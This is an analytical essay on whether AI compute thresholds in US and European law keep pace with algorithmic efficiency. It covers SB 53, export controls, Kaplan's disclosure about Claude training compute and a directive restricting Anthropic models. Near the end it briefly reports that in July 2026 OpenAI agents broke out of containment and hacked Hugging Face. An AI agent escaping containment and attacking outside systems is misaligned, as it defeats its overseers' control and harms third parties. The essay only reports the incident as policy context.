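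Bradley expected demand for electricity to rise greatly over the next five to ten years even if AI stopped improving, because of batteries, chip factories and other manufacturing returning to the United States. AI agents would add to this demand, since companies might run them throughout the economy using many times more compute than in 2025. He saw building too little as the danger, and gives less attention to the risk that the demand from AI might not arrive.

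Bradley correctly forecast that Trump would support construction. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster permitting and more power generation, and the president signed an order that month to speed up permits for data centres. Bradley had noted that Biden's administration supported similar industrial policies, so this was one of his safer predictions.

### Bradley's later statements

Reletter's *AI Pathways* page lists only one more essay on the blog, *Glimpses of AI Progress*, from March 2025. Bradley opens it by calling 2025 "a year for strategic clarity" and sets out to explain where AI is headed and how companies and governments are likely to react. He wrote it for a general reader, whereas the January essay was mainly for people in the field.

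*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) is an essay on whether AI that automates AI research would quickly become superintelligent. In it, Tom Reed quotes Bradley as warning against treating AI labs as "a black box separate from the world", inside which AI can improve without outside help. Reed thanks Bradley for feedback and credits him with putting forward versions of the essay's main idea in an earlier series of tweets, though the full argument is Reed's own.

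Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise. Programmers have left an enormous record of their work online, but there is no such record of how people negotiate with a militia or run a large company, and more efficient learning can't help much if the data doesn't exist. Reed doubts that simulations could replace the missing data, because a system would struggle to tell whether it was improving, and because customers' preferences only show up when they make real choices. So he expects AI companies to need wide deployment before their systems master most kinds of work. He thinks this holds even if an AI could learn how to learn quickly and pick up the rest after deployment, because its designers would need a wide range of real problems to develop such a method.

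If Bradley and Reed are right, the compute that companies use to serve customers matters for progress as well as revenue. A country short of chips could fall behind partly because it deploys fewer systems and learns less from them. That would strengthen the case for controlling chips like the H20, which is much better at running models than at training them. But a country with a large industrial economy might learn a lot from cheaper models running on weaker chips. Reed does not apply his argument to export controls.

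The quotation fits what Bradley wrote in January 2025, when he already expected agents deployed across the economy to drive much of the demand for compute.

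## How far do more efficient algorithms weaken compute rules?

A compute threshold is a fixed number, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today and algorithmic efficiency improves r-fold a year, it will take 10^26 / r^t operations after t years. At threefold a year, the requirement falls to 10^25 in about 25 months, and at sixfold in about 15. The cost falls with it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim assumes what he calls an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for a leading 2023 chip. At that price, 10^26 operations cost roughly $125 million and 10^25 cost roughly $12.5 million, before any fall in chip prices.

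### Estimating the rate

Efficiency is hard to measure because developers have improved their methods and bought more compute at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, try to separate the two. They start by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks and this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have some benchmarks in common, the method can also compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

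They then relate capability to training compute, F:

C = k log F + q

The number k measures how much extra compute increases capability, and q measures the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share algorithms and data, so compute should explain most of the difference in their capability. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

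The answer depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly saving in compute (95% interval) | Time for 10^26 to fall to 10^25, at the central rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 17 months |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 20 months |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 9 months |

A low k means that extra compute helped little, so the formula gives algorithms a larger share of the progress. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9 times, with a range of 3 to 40 times.

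The formula also assumes that the saving is the same at every scale, although it could be larger at 10^25 operations than at 10^21. Benchmark scores also depend on how much compute a model uses while taking the test, so some of the apparent saving in training compute may come from using more compute for inference. The rate can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

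Legislators should not rely on the sixfold figure. But even if algorithms become only three times as efficient each year, a fixed compute threshold will be ten times too high for the capabilities it was meant to cover after about two years. Almost two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 in California's legislature and SB 53 taking effect.

### Claude models below 10^26

Some of the best models already fall below the American threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. In a forum post,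 *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN notes a later clarification that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning.

Observers had expected more developers to cross the 10^26 threshold. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, were thought to exceed it, but that other major developers would probably cross it soon. It also warned that efficiency gains could allow riskier models to fall below the threshold.

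More efficient algorithms have a mixed effect on California's SB 53. The law defines a frontier model by its compute, so a company doesn't owe the state's transparency report for a model below 10^26. But a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it trains, or starts to train, a single model above that threshold. Anthropic therefore remains covered if its largest model crosses it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the Mythos and Fable models may well do so, but this is a guess. If efficiency let a company build all its best models below 10^26, the law would no longer cover it, even though no one had decided to exempt it.

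The European threshold of 10^25 probably still catches most of these models. But Kaplan wrote that many used considerably less than 10^26, so some could be close to 10^25.

The disclosure also shows how little outsiders can tell about the compute used to train a model. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, and has now roughly halved his estimate of the chips involved. He is also unsure about the number format. Chips usually perform eight-bit operations about twice as fast as sixteen-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same time can produce quite different totals, and Biden's order and the European Act count both kinds equally. Regulators will mostly have to ask the developer whether a model is over the threshold.

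### Compute that thresholds leave out

Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of what goes into a capable model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and training strengthens whatever produced good answers. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. The Californian and European laws count this compute, but many older estimates leave it out, so anyone comparing a new model with an old one has to check what the figures include.

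Inference compute is a harder problem. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 10,000-token answer uses 2 × 10^15 operations. If a user has the model make thousands of attempts at a problem, check them and combine the best, it might generate 100 million tokens and use 2 × 10^19 operations. With 10,000 times as much computation, the model may solve much harder problems, but its legal status is the same.

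A legislator can't fix this simply by adding inference to the total. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it doesn't know how much inference its customers will buy. A popular chatbot answering homework questions could use far more inference in total than one dangerous project. It would make more sense to test models with an inference budget close to what a well-funded user could afford.

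Several proposals would measure something other than a single training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want each company to log all the compute it uses, in chip-hours, and publish the share that goes to different activities. In their illustration, a company that has agreed to slow down uses 20% of its compute for research to make models more capable, compared with 66% for a company running at full speed. This would count the experiments and reinforcement learning that lead up to a model, whichever run they belong to. But someone has to decide which research counts as making models more capable, and they concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think the error could be about 6% with stronger auditing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing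 how companies allocate compute, along with how much of their AI research is done by AI.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Such limits would account for better pretraining algorithms, because loss measures the result of training rather than the computation used. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses gains made at that stage.

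### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim responds to complaints about accuracy by saying that a threshold is only a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, describes the same idea as a two-stage system. Regulators would require every model above the threshold to be tested for dangerous capabilities, and restrict only those that fail. Testing every new model instead would hurt small companies and waste effort on thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

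This is a good answer to the objection that some large models are harmless, since those models only have to be tested. It addresses the efficiency problem less well, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. The filter is only useful if dangerous capabilities appear first in models above the threshold. That was a reasonable assumption in 2024, but Kaplan's disclosure makes it less reasonable for a threshold of 10^26.

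Governments can change compute thresholds. Under the AI Act, the European Commission must amend the Act's threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as algorithmic improvements. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the state law's definitions need updating. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the department may advise legislators to redefine who is covered.

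Whether the threshold should rise or fall is less clear. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall by a factor of 216 over three years, to about 4.6 × 10^23, to keep covering the same capability. At Heim's rental price, a training run of that size costs under $600,000, so the rule would start to cover universities and small companies. Following the frontier could instead mean raising the threshold as the leading companies use more compute. Transformer leaves this question open, and Heim doesn't think it is obvious that thresholds need adjusting for efficiency at all. The choice depends on the rule's purpose. A regulator who wants early warning of new dangers can follow the largest developers, but one who wants to control everyone with a known dangerous capability has to keep lowering the threshold until the rule becomes unworkable.

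Combining compute with other tests avoids some of this. The European Commission can already designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above the threshold. Lawmakers could also apply duties to any developer of general-purpose models whose revenue exceeds a certain level, which would cover Anthropic however much compute it used to train its models. A revenue test would miss a small company with an unusually good model, so it works best alongside capability tests.

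Even a well-chosen compute threshold only settles which models and companies a law covers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That reporting requirement depends mainly on the harm an incident causes, so a lower compute threshold wouldn't have helped. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

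### Who gains from efficiency

Better algorithms also help the companies with the most compute. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance. The performance effect gives everyone, including those already ahead, more performance from the same investment. A large investor therefore reaches a new capability first. By the time a smaller one catches up to that level, the large investor has advanced further.

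If two developers use the same algorithms and their compute budgets stay constant, the smaller one reaches each capability log(R) / log(r) years after the larger one, where R is the ratio between their budgets and r is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. With a hundredfold difference in budgets, the delay is about 50 months if efficiency grows threefold a year, 31 months at sixfold and 25 months at ninefold, so faster progress shortens the larger developer's head start. The delay is longer if the larger developer keeps its algorithms secret, and shorter if both developers also add compute every year.

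This supports using compute rules for early warning. If the largest developers find a dangerous capability first, a government that watches them has some time to prepare before the capability spreads. But the performance effect protects people only if someone uses the better model for defence, for example to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. A group designing a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough for the job, even if a better one exists elsewhere.

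### Chip controls

The same formula applies to export controls, which leave Chinese developers with fewer chips than they would otherwise have. The controls delay these developers, but faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay. If Chinese developers have a tenth of American developers' compute and equally good algorithms, they would reach each capability about 25 months later if algorithmic efficiency triples each year and about 15 months later if it grows sixfold.

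The licence requirement in the remote-access rule of November 2026 begins at about 760 H200 chips. At about 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, these chips would perform almost 10^25 operations in a year. A Chinese company could therefore stay just under the limit and still complete a training run about the size of the European threshold. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a run of that size could achieve in about 15 months a capability that takes 10^26 operations today. The limit would still prevent the company from renting enough compute in one place to serve a large market or run many big experiments.

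DeepSeek is the usual example of more efficient algorithms defeating export controls. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. But DeepSeek used Nvidia H800 chips, which American companies could legally sell to China until October 2023. V3 is therefore good evidence that a skilled team can do a lot with modest compute, but weaker evidence of what such a team could do under tighter controls.

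Kaplan's disclosure gives critics of the controls a stronger argument. If an American company with plenty of chips can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, a Chinese company needs fewer chips than most people assumed to train a comparable model. Commenters replying to backslashN draw a similar conclusion about international agreements to slow AI. One proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public and rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, covert projects become easier and a pause can't last as long. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that even with the latest efficiency gains, matching the first version of Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations.

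Supporters of the controls can point to the same article, because Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The total for a final training run leaves out the experiments that led to it, and as CNAS argued, a company short of chips can run fewer of them. Chinese developers have described this problem too. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that most of his team's compute went to serving customers, while OpenAI could use a great deal for research. Chinese companies have some interest in blaming the controls, but Lin's account fits Kaplan's point about research.

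The controls probably slow Chinese companies' research and limit how widely they can deploy their models. They are much less likely to keep any particular capability out of China for long. Even the delay is harder to measure now that the United States has reopened H200 sales, because Chinese developers' progress from 2026 onwards partly reflects those chips.

### From chips to models

The June 2026 directive restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models directly. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes it as the government's most significant step until then to restrict access to the most advanced models.

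The directive named two models, so the amount of compute Anthropic had used to train them didn't matter. More efficient algorithms can't weaken this kind of rule the way they weaken a compute threshold. But the government has to know already that a model is dangerous before naming it, and a threshold is one of the few easy ways to decide which models to examine. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order setting up government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but participation was voluntary.

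A case-by-case order also gives companies little idea of what the government will object to. Anthropic said the directive did not specify the national security concerns behind it. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. A compute threshold is crude, but a developer can at least work out in advance whether it applies.

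Anthropic could comply within hours because it controlled access to both models, which would have been impossible with open-weight ones.
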